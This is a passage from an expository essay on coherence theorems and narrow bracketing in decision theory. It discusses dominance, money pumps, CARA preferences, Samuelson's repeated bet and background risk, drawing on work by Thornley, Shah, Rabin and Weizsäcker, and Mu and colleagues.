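The example assumes much more about Robert's aims than the fruit trades assume about Alice's. He must value money only as a way to save lives, and he must value every life equally. Yudkowsky then drops the second assumption. Suppose Robert moves $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children. Six fewer people survive, but that isn't a mistake if he values one child more than four old people. His choices become a mistake if he also twice gives up saving one child to save two old people, because the three decisions together save the same number of children as before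 and four fewer old people.

The more distinctions Robert draws between patients, the harder it is to show that he has wasted anything. If boys and girls count separately, he can favour either, as long as he trades one against the other at a constant rate. If every patient counts separately, and he can't afford both the liver and the dialysis machine, he can buy the liver, since nothing else on the list saves Johnny. He can still waste money by leaving it unspent, but hardly any way of spending it all would be dominated.

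### Probabilities as weights

So far the agents have known what they would get. The best-known extension to uncertainty is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives a short version, with a set of possible worlds, a utility function, and an agent whose observations rule out some of the worlds. Dominance here is statewise, with the worlds as the states. By the theorem, the agent could have reached every undominated strategy by giving each world a probability, updating on its observations, and maximising expected utility.

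This is the supporting-weights result again, with worlds in place of fruits. A strategy's utility in each world counts as a separate "good", and the weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities. Averaging is fair this time because utilities already reflect the agent's attitude to risk.

Suppose a farmer must choose a crop before knowing whether the year will be wet. Rice has a utility of 10 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, millet has 0 and 10, and maize has 6 in either. A farmer who plants maize acts as if the chance of a wet year were between 40% and 60%. If only one year in ten is wet, millet has an expected utility of 9, so the farmer gives up a third of that by planting maize. But maize is still undominated, and the theorem provides no grounds for objecting to it, because it requires the farmer to have some probabilities but doesn't require them to be accurate.

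### Are there any coherence theorems?

Writers on AI safety have often cited this theorem and several others to support the much stronger claim that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to end up with dominated results. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that nobody has proved this. The most famous of these results, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, derives expected utility from the four axioms and doesn't involve dominance. Dutch book theorems do involve sure losses, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem is also about dominance, but it assumes a utility function, which an agent has only if its preferences are already transitive and complete.

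Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. This requires more than always choosing something. Suppose someone can't decide between a career in medicine and one in music. If they were indifferent, an extra dollar a year for the doctor would make them prefer medicine. If it doesn't, they have what philosophers call a preferential gap, and no single utility function can represent their preferences.

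Money-pump arguments might show that such gaps lead to trouble, but they depend on assumptions about how agents choose, and Thornley describes a policy that he thinks would let an agent with gaps avoid every money pump. This matters because Gustafsson assumes completeness in his arguments for transitivity, continuity, and the version of independence that expected utility theory needs.

Some critics replied that the theorem Thornley wanted follows trivially from the complete class theorem. Another, commenting on *There are no coherence theorems*, thought that the post proved too much, because the same reasoning would imply that there are no impossibility theorems about voting. Arrow's result that no ranked voting system can meet a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions also has assumptions that one can reject. The commenter asked for a plausible example of a powerful and economically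 useful system with incomplete preferences.

Thornley is right about what the theorems establish, though the critics have a point about the word "theorem". All of the theorems assume something at the start, whether axioms, a utility function or a willingness to bet. They don't establish the stronger claim that an agent must have those things or suffer for lacking them. Completeness may be a reasonable assumption, but the theorems don't derive it.

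A later forum post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the stronger claim as a precise conjecture and shows that it is false. The conjecture concerns a player who knows the rules of a game but not a hidden fact about the world. The player's preferences are transitive, but they may be unable to compare some pairs of outcomes. According to the conjecture, every strategy either maximises expected utility, for some probabilities and some utilities that respect the player's preferences, or is dominated by another strategy.

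In the counterexample, the hidden fact is a whole number. The player can name a number or refuse to play, in which case nothing happens. They lose if they name the hidden number and win if they name any other. Refusing is undominated, because any number they name might be the hidden one. But refusing doesn't maximise expected utility on any probabilities. Suppose losing is a million times as bad as winning is good. At least one of the first two million numbers must have a probability of no more than one in two million, and naming that number is better on average than refusing. However bad losing is, there is always a number improbable enough that naming it is better than refusing.

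The basket of 4 and 4 fails for a similar reason. If the player picks at random from the first two million numbers, their chance of losing is at most one in two million, whatever the hidden number is. So once we know how bad losing is, some random strategy has higher expected utility than refusing does in every possible world. Refusing is undominated only because the post compares the outcomes in each world without measuring how much better one is than another, and without averaging.

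One commenter objected that a player who turns down every good bet because losing is possible is surely doing something wrong, whether or not the strategy is dominated. The post's author replied that the objection can't appeal to good odds, because the theorem is supposed to prove that odds exist. The commenter described a merely suboptimal strategy, which a test for dominance doesn't rule out. The post leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum number of turns.

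### The claim that any behaviour maximises something

Even a true theorem of this sort might have little content. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* shows that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action, and let U(h, a) be 1 if the agent would take a after h, and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step and any other behaviour scores less, so the agent maximises U perfectly. Shah concludes that we cannot infer from an agent's coherence whether it pursues goals in the ordinary sense.

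Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives two good illustrations, although she disagrees with Shah about what follows. A creature that lies on the ground twitching maximises a utility function that ranks those exact twitches highest. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money to end up where they began, but they have not been money-pumped, because they wanted to spend some time in Paris.

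One can defend Alice in the same way. Perhaps she enjoys haggling, and an afternoon of it is worth three apples to her. One can also defend choosing gambles A and D in the earlier experiment, although that pair was ten pence worse than B and C. Someone who turned down the sure £2.40 and then won nothing might regret it all evening, and might gladly pay ten pence to avoid that.

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, answer the objection by assuming in advance that the agent values only the final state it reaches. The agent moves through a series of states, and each of its actions has a known effect. They prove that some ways of behaving can't be optimal for any values over final states, unless all final states are equally good. Suppose the agent could move from any state to any other at every step but always stays where it is. If this is optimal, X must be at least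 as good as Y, because an agent that starts in X stays there when it could move to Y. Y must be at least as good as X for the same reason. This holds for every pair of states, so all states must be equally good.

The agent in this example meets no trader and pays for nothing. If some final state is better than others, the agent just forgoes a benefit whenever it starts in a worse state. The proof also covers agents that are only nearly optimal, because if such an agent chooses inconsistently between two states, their values must be close.

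Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their theorem involves no uncertainty and that their proof fails if the agent can't see which state it is in. They also infer preferences from choices alone. An agent that can't compare the states would also stay put, and its behavior isn't dominated, because it didn't prefer any state it passed up. In that case, the theorem shows only that no set of values explains the agent's behavior, which is weaker than showing that the agent has lost something.

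They do show why Shah's recipe works. It rewards the agent for each step, and large enough rewards can justify any behaviour. If only the destination counts, some behaviour can't be justified. Whether Alice's three missing apples are a loss also depends on what counts, so a claim that her result is dominated must include a claim about what she doesn't care about.

### When are two outcomes the same?

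One way to limit the excuses is to restrict what an agent may reasonably care about. Gustafsson needs this restriction because otherwise an agent could always escape a money pump by redescribing what it got. The candidate who paid the dean $20 to keep a free professorship could say that having a professorship less $20 when they could have kept it for nothing is a different outcome from simply having a professorship less $20. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them.

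Suppose someone prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look circular, but staying at home may be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when it is Rome. It is reasonable to mind being a coward, so Gustafsson allows "at home" and "at home as a coward" to count as different outcomes, which means the preferences are not circular.

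Gustafsson thinks it is irrational for an agent to mind being money-pumped for its own sake. By the time the agent has to choose, it can no longer keep the thing for free, and he thinks it irrational to care about a cost that can't be recovered. It is still irrational to pay for something you can have for free, because you want the money. But the fact that you once could have had it for free is no further reason to refuse to pay.

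This is a rule about which desires are reasonable, and Gustafsson admits that it takes him beyond a purely formal theory of decision. Anyone who disagrees with him about which desires are reasonable will also disagree about which agents have been exploited. Regret is a hard case because, although the lost opportunity is in the past, the miserable evening is still to come, and wanting to avoid it doesn't seem irrational. A person who pays ten pence to avoid it may be buying peace of mind, not simply wasting the money.

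Grace would look at the facts about the particular agent. She imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. An observer could explain these choices by supposing that the assistant likes agreeing to things. But if it is actually driven by a liking for better memberships and a liking for saving money, and weighs them differently at each step, then by its own standards it is giving money away for nothing and has a reason to change. She compares the two cases to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy just to spend time there together, while the other has a problem because they can't agree on where to go.

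Grace concedes that it isn't always clear what counts as a preference inside an agent. Her approach also allows some odd preferences. A creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is consistent if it really cares about Tuesdays. But suppose the creature is your assistant, and after you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, it buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The assistant got what it wanted, but the two of you could have had the same ball for $2 less.

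### Fixing the aims in advance

To call a result dominated, we need a list of the things the agent cares about and whether it wants more or less of each. We also need to know that nothing else, such as the pleasure of trading or the day of the week, matters to it. The list is an empirical claim about the agent, and it has little value if an observer draws it up after seeing the choices.

The participants who chose among A, B, C and D knew from the instructions that they would get one combined payment, so none of them could reasonably think that the first decision stood alone. That doesn't rule out regret as a reason for choosing A and D, but a further experiment might. If participants know that they will never learn the outcomes of the gambles they turned down, they have much less to regret, and anyone who still chooses A and D needs another justification.

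The agent can also rank the totals itself. A person who rejects A and D when the four joint results appear in a single list has shown their preference about the money. If they then choose A and D when the decisions come separately, most likely they either didn't add up the results or care about something in the separate decisions. Telling them the total and offering a switch would help to distinguish these explanations, since someone who switches at once probably hadn't added up the results.

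If an agent really has an aim, that aim should also affect what it does in other situations. If Alice enjoys haggling, she ought to haggle even when she has nothing to gain, and to turn down a shop that sells the same fruit for less but doesn't haggle. If the creature cares about Tuesdays, it should pay extra to have a delivery moved from Monday to Tuesday. Shah's utility function fails this kind of test, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the agent will do in every situation.

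## When does deciding separately lead to a dominated combination?

People who choose A and D in the earlier experiment avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. But a narrow bracketer can choose a dominated combination without such a reversal. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that this can happen whenever someone's caution about a gamble changes as all its payoffs rise or fall by the same amount. Under expected utility theory, this is true of all but one small family of attitudes to risk.

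### The risk premium

A person's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure amount they find as good as the gamble. Their risk premium is the gamble's expected value minus that amount, which is the most expected value they would give up to avoid the risk. It is positive if they dislike the risk, negative if they like it, and zero if they are risk neutral.

Gamble B in the experiment (£0 or £10) is gamble D (−£10 or £0) shifted up by £10, meaning that £10 is added to every payoff. B is worth £2.50 on average, so someone who prefers a sure £2.40 (A) has a risk premium of at least ten pence for it. D has an average loss of £7.50, so someone who prefers D to a sure loss of £7.50 has a premium of zero or less for it. The shift therefore raises their premium by at least the ten pence they lose by choosing A and D.

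### The same risk at two prices

The first of Rabin and Weizsäcker's three propositions generalises this. Suppose someone's premium for a gamble changes by more than some amount δ when the gamble is shifted. Then there is a pair of independent choices in which, if they bracket narrowly, they will pick a combination dominated by δ, meaning they could have had the same risk and at least δ more money.

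To prove it, let L be a gamble with expected value m and risk premium p. The shifted gamble L + s has expected value m + s. Suppose its risk premium is larger, p + d. (If it is smaller, the two gambles swap roles.) The certainty equivalents are then m − p for L and m + s − p − d for L + s. Let e be a very small amount of money.

1. Offer the person a choice between L + s and a sure amount just above its certainty equivalent, m + s − p − d + e. They take the sure amount.
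2. Offer them a choice between L and a sure amount just below its certainty equivalent, m − p − e. They take the gamble.
3. Together they now have L plus a sure m + s − p − d + e.
4. With the opposite choices, they would have had L + s plus a sure m − p − e, which has the same odds as L plus a sure m + s − p − e.
5. The opposite choices therefore pay d − 2e more, with the same risk. Since e can be as small as we like, the loss can come as close to d as we like.

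The proof assumes that the person prefers more money to less, can compare any two gambles, and has a certainty equivalent for each gamble. It doesn't assume expected utility, so it also covers people who give small probabilities too much weight.

Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the payoff, a common textbook way to represent caution. They consider two gambles, each with two equally likely payoffs.

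| Gamble | Average | Expected utility | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 or £100 | £50 | (0 + 10)/2 = 5 | £25 | £25 |
| £576 or £676 | £626 | (24 + 26)/2 = 25 | £625 | £1 |

Suppose they can have £26 instead of the first gamble and £624 instead of the second. Judging each choice by itself, they take the £26 and the second gamble, which gives them an equal chance of £602 or £702. The first gamble and the £624 would have given them an equal chance of £624 or £724. They gave up £24 on average to avoid a £100 risk in one decision, then accepted an identical risk in the other for an average gain of £2. The combination they chose is therefore £22 worse, whatever their attitude to risk. If they had applied the square-root rule to the totals, they would have taken both gambles.

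### Preferences that escape

The proof fails for someone whose premium never changes when a gamble is shifted. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Under expected utility, CARA requires a utility function of the form a − b·exp(−rx), where x is the payoff and r measures aversion to risk. As r approaches zero, the curve becomes a straight line, which represents risk neutrality.

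For example, suppose each extra £10 adds half as much utility as the £10 before it, so that £0 has a utility of 0, £10 has 1/2, £20 has 3/4 and £30 has 7/8. A gamble with a one-third chance of nothing and a two-thirds chance of £20 has an expected utility of 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. Its certainty equivalent is therefore £10, which is £3.33 below its average payoff. If we add £10 to both payoffs, the expected utility becomes 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 7/8 = 3/4. The certainty equivalent rises by £10 to £20, so the premium is still £3.33. The premium stays constant in this way for any CARA function, because adding a fixed sum to every payoff multiplies every exp(−rx) by the same factor.

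Rabin and Weizsäcker note that the converse of their propositions also holds, so someone with CARA preferences never chooses a dominated combination of independent gambles. This is because exp(−r(X + Y)) equals exp(−rX) times exp(−rY), and when X and Y are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages. X therefore doesn't affect which option for Y is best. Two independent copies of the gamble above give a 1/9 chance of nothing, a 4/9 chance of £20 and a 4/9 chance of £40. With the same utilities, and 15/16 for £40, the expected utility is 3/4, so the pair is worth £20 to this person, twice as much as one copy. Their separate choices are also the ones they would have made by comparing all the totals, so the result isn't suboptimal either.

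Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, show that, in general, narrow and broad bracketing always lead to the same choices only if money values add up in this way, so that the value of two things together is the sum of their separate values. For choices about quantities of several goods instead of risks, this requires linear utility. An example is a worker who always wants exactly one dollar for one more task, however many they have already agreed to do. Most people get tired, so the price they ask should depend on their other commitments. If it doesn't, they may accept work they would turn down if they considered the total, though the total need not be dominated.

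Some preferences outside expected utility theory also avoid dominated combinations. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) characterises every way of valuing gambles in money that respects stochastic dominance and adds up across independent gambles. Each is a weighted average of the certainty equivalents of people with different degrees of constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). If the average includes both a cautious person's certainty equivalent and a risk-loving person's, someone who follows it might insure their house and also buy lottery tickets. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) derives the same class of valuations for players who may treat unrelated games separately.

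Such a person would still never choose A and D. Because B is D plus £10, they value B at exactly £10 more than D. If they prefer £2.40 to B, they value D at a loss of £7.60 or worse, so they will accept the sure loss of £7.50 instead. Dominated combinations therefore come from treating the same risk differently depending on the sum added to it, and mixing caution with a taste for risk doesn't by itself lead to them.

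### How much a single pair can cost

By the first proposition, any change in the premium can lead to a loss of nearly that size, but finding the largest change means searching through all possible gambles. Rabin and Weizsäcker's second proposition gives a shortcut for people who maximise expected utility. It compares the person's utility curve over some range of payoffs with CARA curves. Money is on the horizontal axis, so the horizontal gap between two curves is an amount of money. Each CARA curve has a point where its horizontal gap from the person's curve is widest, and K is the smallest of these widest gaps. Some pair of independent choices, with payoffs inside the range, will lead a narrow bracketer to give up K or an amount as close to K as we like.

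The proof starts from the fact that a CARA curve has three adjustable numbers, enough to pass through any three rising points. If the person's curve were K away from the best-fitting CARA curve at only three points, on alternating sides, one could adjust the CARA curve to fit better. So there are at least four such points. Call them x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, in increasing order, and suppose the person's curve is K to the right of the CARA curve at x₁ and x₃, and K to the left at x₂ and x₄.

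Suppose a gamble between x₁ and x₃ has a certainty equivalent of x₂ for this person. Compared with the CARA curve, the person needs K more money to reach the same utility at either payoff, and K less at the certainty equivalent, so their risk premium is 2K higher than the CARA premium. If the gamble is shifted upwards until its certainty equivalent is x₃, their premium can't be higher than the CARA premium, because the person's curve is as far to the right at x₃ as it ever gets. The shift doesn't change the CARA premium, so the person's premium has fallen by at least 2K.

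Sometimes the range is too short to slide the gamble that far. Rabin and Weizsäcker therefore use shorter gambles, for which the premium changes by at least K, and show that at least one of them always fits. The argument is similar if x₁ and x₃ are on the left instead.

The loss from the worst pair is at least K and can be larger. For most of the utility functions economists use, including the square root, K grows without limit as the range widens. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate K at about $183 for the typical respondent to a survey with hypothetical payoffs. They caution that people are less likely to bracket narrowly when the sums are very large.

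### A little narrowness is enough

Because few people ignore their other choices completely, Rabin and Weizsäcker consider someone who scores each combination as w times the expected utility of the total payoff, plus 1 − w times the sum of the expected utilities of each decision's payoff. This person brackets narrowly when w is 0 and broadly when w is 1. The third proposition is that, unless the utility function is CARA, every w below 1 leaves the person open to a dominated combination in some pair of independent choices, each between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds.

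The square-root example shows how this works. The offers of £26 and £624 lead to the dominated pair only if w is below about 18%. Above that, the person takes both gambles. But suppose w is a half and we change the offers:

- The first choice is between a sure £27 and an equal chance of £0 or £100.
- The second is between a sure £10,049 and an equal chance of £10,000 or £10,100.

The combination with the highest score is the £27 with the second gamble, which pays £10,027 or £10,127. The opposite choices would pay £10,049 or £10,149, again £22 more. When the total is this large, £100 more or less hardly changes its square root, so the risk has little effect on the broad half of the score. The narrow half is still much higher for the sure £27, because it is calculated as if the first payoff were all the money the person would get. For someone with a higher w, we can raise the payoffs in the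 second choice further.

The general proof uses very small gambles at two payoff levels where the person's aversion to risk differs. The broad part of the score treats both gambles as small risks around the same total, so it affects both in the same way, and at suitably chosen levels the difference due to the narrow part remains. The broad part can even be CARA as long as the narrow part isn't. But because the gambles are small, the loss may be tiny, and this proposition sets no minimum on it, whereas K does for someone who brackets completely narrowly.

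### Gambles on the same event

CARA preferences protect a narrow bracketer only when the gambles are independent. Suppose one of three cards will be turned over at random, and a person holds three tickets, each matched to a different card. Each ticket pays £20 unless its card comes up. It therefore has a two-thirds chance of paying, and the person in the CARA example values it at £10. If they are offered £11 in place of each ticket, in three separate choices, they accept each time and get £33. But two of the three tickets pay whichever card comes up, so keeping all three would have given them exactly £40, which is £7 more in every state.

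Deciding separately can lead anyone who isn't risk neutral to a dominated combination. Suppose a person values a gamble with equally likely payoffs at more or less than its average. They hold as many copies of it as there are payoffs, arranged so that in every state each payoff comes from exactly one copy. Together the copies always pay the average times the number of copies. If the person values the gamble at less than its average, they will give up each copy for slightly more than their certainty equivalent, and end up with less than the copies would have paid. If they value it at more than its average, they will keep every copy instead of taking sure amounts that add up to more.

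A risk-neutral person who decides separately never ends up with a dominated combination. The average payoffs of gambles add up whether or not the gambles are independent, so choosing the highest average each time gives the highest average overall, which no dominated combination can have.

This is the version of the Dutch book theorem mentioned earlier, which goes back to Bruno de Finetti. Rabin and Weizsäcker build on *Dutch Books* (Diecidue and Wakker, 2002), which turns de Finetti's principle into a condition on one person's preferences, without a bookmaker who makes offers in sequence. This avoids the questions about foresight that complicate money pumps. Similarly, in finance, a market allows no riskless profit only if its prices look as if risk-neutral traders had set them.

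| Preferences of a narrow bracketer under expected utility | Only independent gambles | Correlated gambles too |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | never dominated | never dominated |
| CARA, but not risk neutral | never dominated | dominated in some choices |
| Anything else | dominated in some choices | dominated in some choices |

The result for independent gambles covers fewer people, but it is the more surprising of the two. Each of the three tickets pays when another fails, so someone who ignores how they are related has missed the main fact about them. Ignoring a gamble whose outcome has nothing to do with the one at hand is much easier to excuse. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that most risks in life are roughly independent of each other, so the assumption that people neglect only independent choices is considerably weaker. Yet two simple choices are enough to cause a dominated result.

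### Brackets that hold several choices

People may also group some decisions together and keep others apart. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, study someone who sorts several sources of income, such as a salary, investments and rent, into brackets. The person adds up the income within each bracket, taking account of any correlation, finds the certainty equivalent of each total, and then adds these certainty equivalents together. Broad bracketing puts all the sources in one bracket, while narrow bracketing gives each source its own.

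Ke and Zhang add certainty equivalents instead of utilities so that brackets matter only when there is risk. Someone who added utilities with diminishing returns across sources would prefer £1 from each of two sources to £2 from one of them, although both options give £2 for certain.

They prove that, if any correlation between the sources is possible, such a person always respects dominance only if their preferences amount to expected utility over total income, as if there were one bracket. Combining only some of the sources isn't enough unless the person is risk neutral, in which case the brackets make no difference.

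If the sources are independent, the only other way to avoid dominated combinations is to use the same CARA function in every bracket. Using CARA functions with different degrees of caution can lead to a dominated combination. Suppose someone is cautious about their salary, as in the CARA example, and risk neutral about their investments. For their salary, they can have £11 or a two-thirds chance of £20, which they value at £10, so they take the £11. For their investments, they can have £13 or an independent copy of the same gamble, which is worth £13.33 on average, so they take the gamble. The opposite choices would have given them the same risk and £2 more. Neither attitude changes with the size of the payoffs, but the person treats the same risk differently depending on its source.

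Ke and Zhang also show that, if we describe a person's preferences with the coarsest brackets that fit them, the person respects dominance on a group of sources, whatever the correlations, exactly when a single bracket contains the whole group. So if one person's brackets are made by merging another's, the first person respects dominance wherever the second does. If neither person's brackets can be made by merging the other's, neither respects dominance everywhere the other does. Merging some brackets also doesn't prevent dominated combinations across those that remain separate. For example, someone who combines only salary with investments respects dominance on that pair but can still end up with a dominated combination of investments and rent.

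### Why a trap's existence doesn't make it common

All of these results show that some set of choices leads to a dominated combination. Rabin and Weizsäcker say that they don't address how common such situations are.

In the first square-root example, the person chooses a dominated pair only if the sure amount in the first choice is above £25 and the sure amount in the second, measured from that gamble's lower payoff of £576, is higher than the first but below £49. If both amounts were equally likely to fall anywhere between £0 and £100, only about 3% of pairs would qualify. This is for someone whose premium changes by £24, which is a lot for a £100 risk. The chance is proportional to the square of that change, so someone close to CARA would very rarely meet such a pair by accident.

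But people make many choices, and a hundred decisions contain 4,950 pairs. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that one dominated pair is enough to make the whole combination dominated. If the other decisions are independent of that pair, reversing its two choices adds money to the total without changing the risk. The two gambles needn't be exact copies, because with a loss of £22 their payoffs can differ by a few pounds and the pair is still dominated. How often real decisions are that similar depends on which gambles people face and at what prices, and the theorems assume nothing about either.

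## When does deciding separately cost something without dominance?

Someone who never makes a dominated combination of choices can still give up a lot by deciding separately. Suppose Samuelson's colleague, who refused an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200, gets the same offer every morning for a hundred days. Each time he refuses because, as he told Samuelson, he would feel the loss more than the gain. He gives up an expected $5,000, yet no other combination of answers dominates his.

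### Ten bets and a hundred

If he accepts n bets and wins k of them, his total is 300k − 100n dollars. With ten bets, he loses money only if he wins three or fewer. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten tosses, 1 has no wins, 10 have one, 45 have two and 120 have three, so he loses money in 176 of them, or about 17%. With a hundred bets, he loses money only if he wins 33 or fewer, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,300.

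| Bets accepted | Average total | Chance of losing money | Worst total | Refusing is better if a lost dollar counts more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$50 | 50% | −$100 | 2 gained dollars |
| 10 | +$500 | 17% | −$1,000 | about 14.5 gained dollars |
| 100 | +$5,000 | 0.04% | −$10,000 | about 33,000 gained dollars |

Refusing every bet is undominated because every other option risks a loss. In fact, no number of accepted bets dominates any other, since each extra bet lowers the worst possible total by $100 and raises the best by $200. So if refusing all hundred bets is a mistake, it must be because of how he ranks the totals.

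### Whose refusals are mistakes

The last column of the table extends the earlier calculation for two bets. If he takes all hundred, the losing totals, weighted by probability, add up to 15 cents, and the winning totals, weighted the same way, add up to $5,000.15. Refusing can be right only if he minds losses at least about 33,000 times as much as he likes gains.

The colleague told Samuelson he would refuse one bet, refuse two, and accept a hundred. These answers all make sense if a lost dollar counts four times as much as a gained one and he measures losses from his starting wealth. If he instead measures them from his current wealth each day, he refuses every bet, which is a mistake by his own ranking of the totals.

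In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson thought his colleague was inconsistent and proved a theorem to show why. If someone would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the bets could bring them to, they should refuse any number of bets. They would be better off without the final toss whatever happened before it, so they should drop it. The toss before it is now the final one, so they should drop that too, and so on back to the first.

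The theorem assumes that the person refuses the single bet at every level of wealth. The colleague with a weight of four refuses it when he has won nothing, but once he is $100 ahead he would accept another, because losing it would only return him to where he started. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long sequence can be worth taking if single bets become acceptable at higher levels of wealth.

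A person can meet the condition if each extra $140 adds half as much utility as the $140 before it, whatever they already have. Their caution never changes with wealth, which is called constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). They refuse one bet, ten bets and a hundred, and lose nothing by their own standards. They would also refuse an even chance of losing $140 or winning a billion. It is hard to believe that anyone is really like this, but the axioms of expected utility allow it. Samuelson also mentions a person so close to subsistence that they avoid any chance of a loss.

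Economists more often assume that people worry less about risking a fixed sum as they get richer. Suppose someone's utility is −1/W, where W is their total wealth. With $400, they are indifferent between accepting and refusing a single bet, because the average of −1/600 and −1/300 is −1/400. With more than $400, they should accept it.

Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, analyzes the family of utility functions that includes −1/W. A coefficient measures the risk aversion each function represents, and −1/W has a coefficient of 2. Someone with $10,001 should refuse a single bet only if their coefficient is above 48, but they should refuse all hundred together if it is above 8.5, because losing every toss would leave them with $1. A person with a coefficient of 20 should therefore take one bet but refuse the hundred as a package, which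 is the opposite of what the colleague said. If they were offered the hundred bets separately, refusing them all would be a mistake, and so would accepting them all.

The colleague might defend himself more simply by saying he prefers whichever option is more likely to leave him better off. That rule recommends the hundred bets, but Samuelson shows that it leads to circular preferences. For example, let X be a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $1,000, and Z a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $1,000, with independent draws. The rule ranks X above doing nothing and doing nothing above Z. But Z turns out better than X unless X wins and Z loses, which happens only 26% of the time, so the rule also ranks Z above X. This would expose him to a money pump, which is worse than the choices he was trying to defend.

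### Counting the rest of a person's money

So far the total has included only the bets. But the colleague also had a salary, and perhaps a house and some shares, and he couldn't know exactly what they would be worth at the end of the year. Economists call such uncertainty background risk. Tarsney's earlier result was that enough of it can make an option with a higher average stochastically dominant. In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2023) calculate how much is enough. Their main example is an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11. If the background risk follows a logistic distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, with a standard deviation above about $200, anyone who prefers more money to less should accept the bet.

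For any target level of final wealth, winning the bet helps the person reach it only if the background alone would leave them up to $11 short. Losing stops them from reaching it only if the background alone would put them less than $10 above it. Since they are equally likely to win and lose, accepting improves their chance of reaching the target whenever the background is more likely to fall in the $11 below the target than in the $10 above it. If that is true for every target, refusing is dominated.

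It is easily true for high targets, where higher background amounts are less likely. Low targets are harder because each dollar above the target is a little more likely than each dollar below, and this might outweigh the extra dollar of width.

The Laplace distribution is a convenient case to check. Its probability density is proportional to exp(−|x|/λ), where λ is the scale, so it falls by the same percentage with each dollar away from the centre. Its standard deviation is about 1.41λ. If the background has chance G of falling below a low target, it has chance G × (exp(10/λ) − 1) of landing in the $10 above the target and chance G × (1 − exp(−11/λ)) of landing in the $11 below it.

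| Scale λ | Standard deviation | Chance of the $10 above | Chance of the $11 below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $141 | 10.52% of G | 10.42% of G |
| 110 | $156 | 9.52% of G | 9.52% of G |
| 120 | $170 | 8.69% of G | 8.76% of G |

At a scale of 100, refusing is undominated because it gives a slightly better chance of reaching very low targets. At 120, accepting gives a better chance of reaching every target. The switch comes at a scale of about 110, which agrees with the standard deviation of $156 that Mu and colleagues give for this shape.

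The two chances are equal when exp(10/λ) + exp(−11/λ) = 2, which is also when a CARA person with risk aversion 1/λ is indifferent to the bet. The general theorem defines a bet's riskiness as the λ that makes such a person indifferent to it, and a background's size by how slowly its density rises, in percentage terms, where it rises fastest. If the size is at least as large as the riskiness, refusing the bet is dominated. Mu and colleagues prove that this bound can't be improved.

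The same equation gives Samuelson's bet a riskiness of about 208, so a Laplace background with a standard deviation of $294 would be enough for accepting the bet to dominate refusing it. Adding an independent bet to such a background doesn't reduce its size, so the argument applies again to each further bet. Accepting all hundred then dominates accepting any smaller number. The colleague's refusals were undominated when only the bets counted, but they are dominated once this background is included.

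### What the background has to be like

The theorem requires a background that is independent of the bet, is large enough compared with it, and has no worst case. If someone's other wealth can't fall by more than $5,000, refusing the bet guarantees that they lose no more than that, while accepting could cost them $5,010. Refusing is then undominated, however much the background varies within its limits.

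Finally, the probability of very bad outcomes must not fall too quickly as the outcomes get worse. A normal distribution fails this condition because its density rises more steeply, in percentage terms, the further one goes below its average. But this may matter little in practice. If the background is normal with a standard deviation of $1,000, refusing the $11-or-$10 bet gives a better chance only of reaching targets more than nine standard deviations below the average. The chance of ending up that low is less than one in 10¹⁸, so someone who refuses on those grounds can claim little more than that the refusal is technically undominated.

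The last two conditions are unnecessary if there is a floor under the person's total wealth, such as bankruptcy protection, because losing the bet costs nothing to someone already at the floor. With a floor at zero and normally distributed background wealth averaging $100,000, a standard deviation of about $3,320 is enough. A floor also encourages risk-taking by itself. *Outside options and risk attitude* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) proves that adding a fallback that someone can use after a gamble goes badly always makes them less averse to risk. Background risk, by contrast, can make a gamble more or less attractive, depending on the gamble and the distribution of the background.

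The theorem is consistent with the earlier result that CARA people never choose dominated combinations of independent gambles, because that result holds for gambles whose expected utility is finite. In that case, a CARA person ignores independent background risk and keeps refusing any bet they would refuse without it. But if the background risk is large enough for the theorem to apply to a bet they refuse, its bad outcomes are so likely that their expected utility is minus infinity whether they accept or refuse, so their utility function can't rank the two options.

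Mu and colleagues conclude that no theory can combine caution about small bets, respect for dominance, and attention to background risk of a plausible size. They cite a survey in which 71% of the clients of an American bank, whose median wealth was above $10 million, refused a hypothetical bet with even chances of winning $550 or losing $500. Refusing this bet is dominated for anyone with logistic background risk that has a standard deviation of about $10,000. For comparison, the value of $100,000 in an ordinary share index fund has a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year. The clients must therefore have either ignored their investments or been willing to accept a dominated result.

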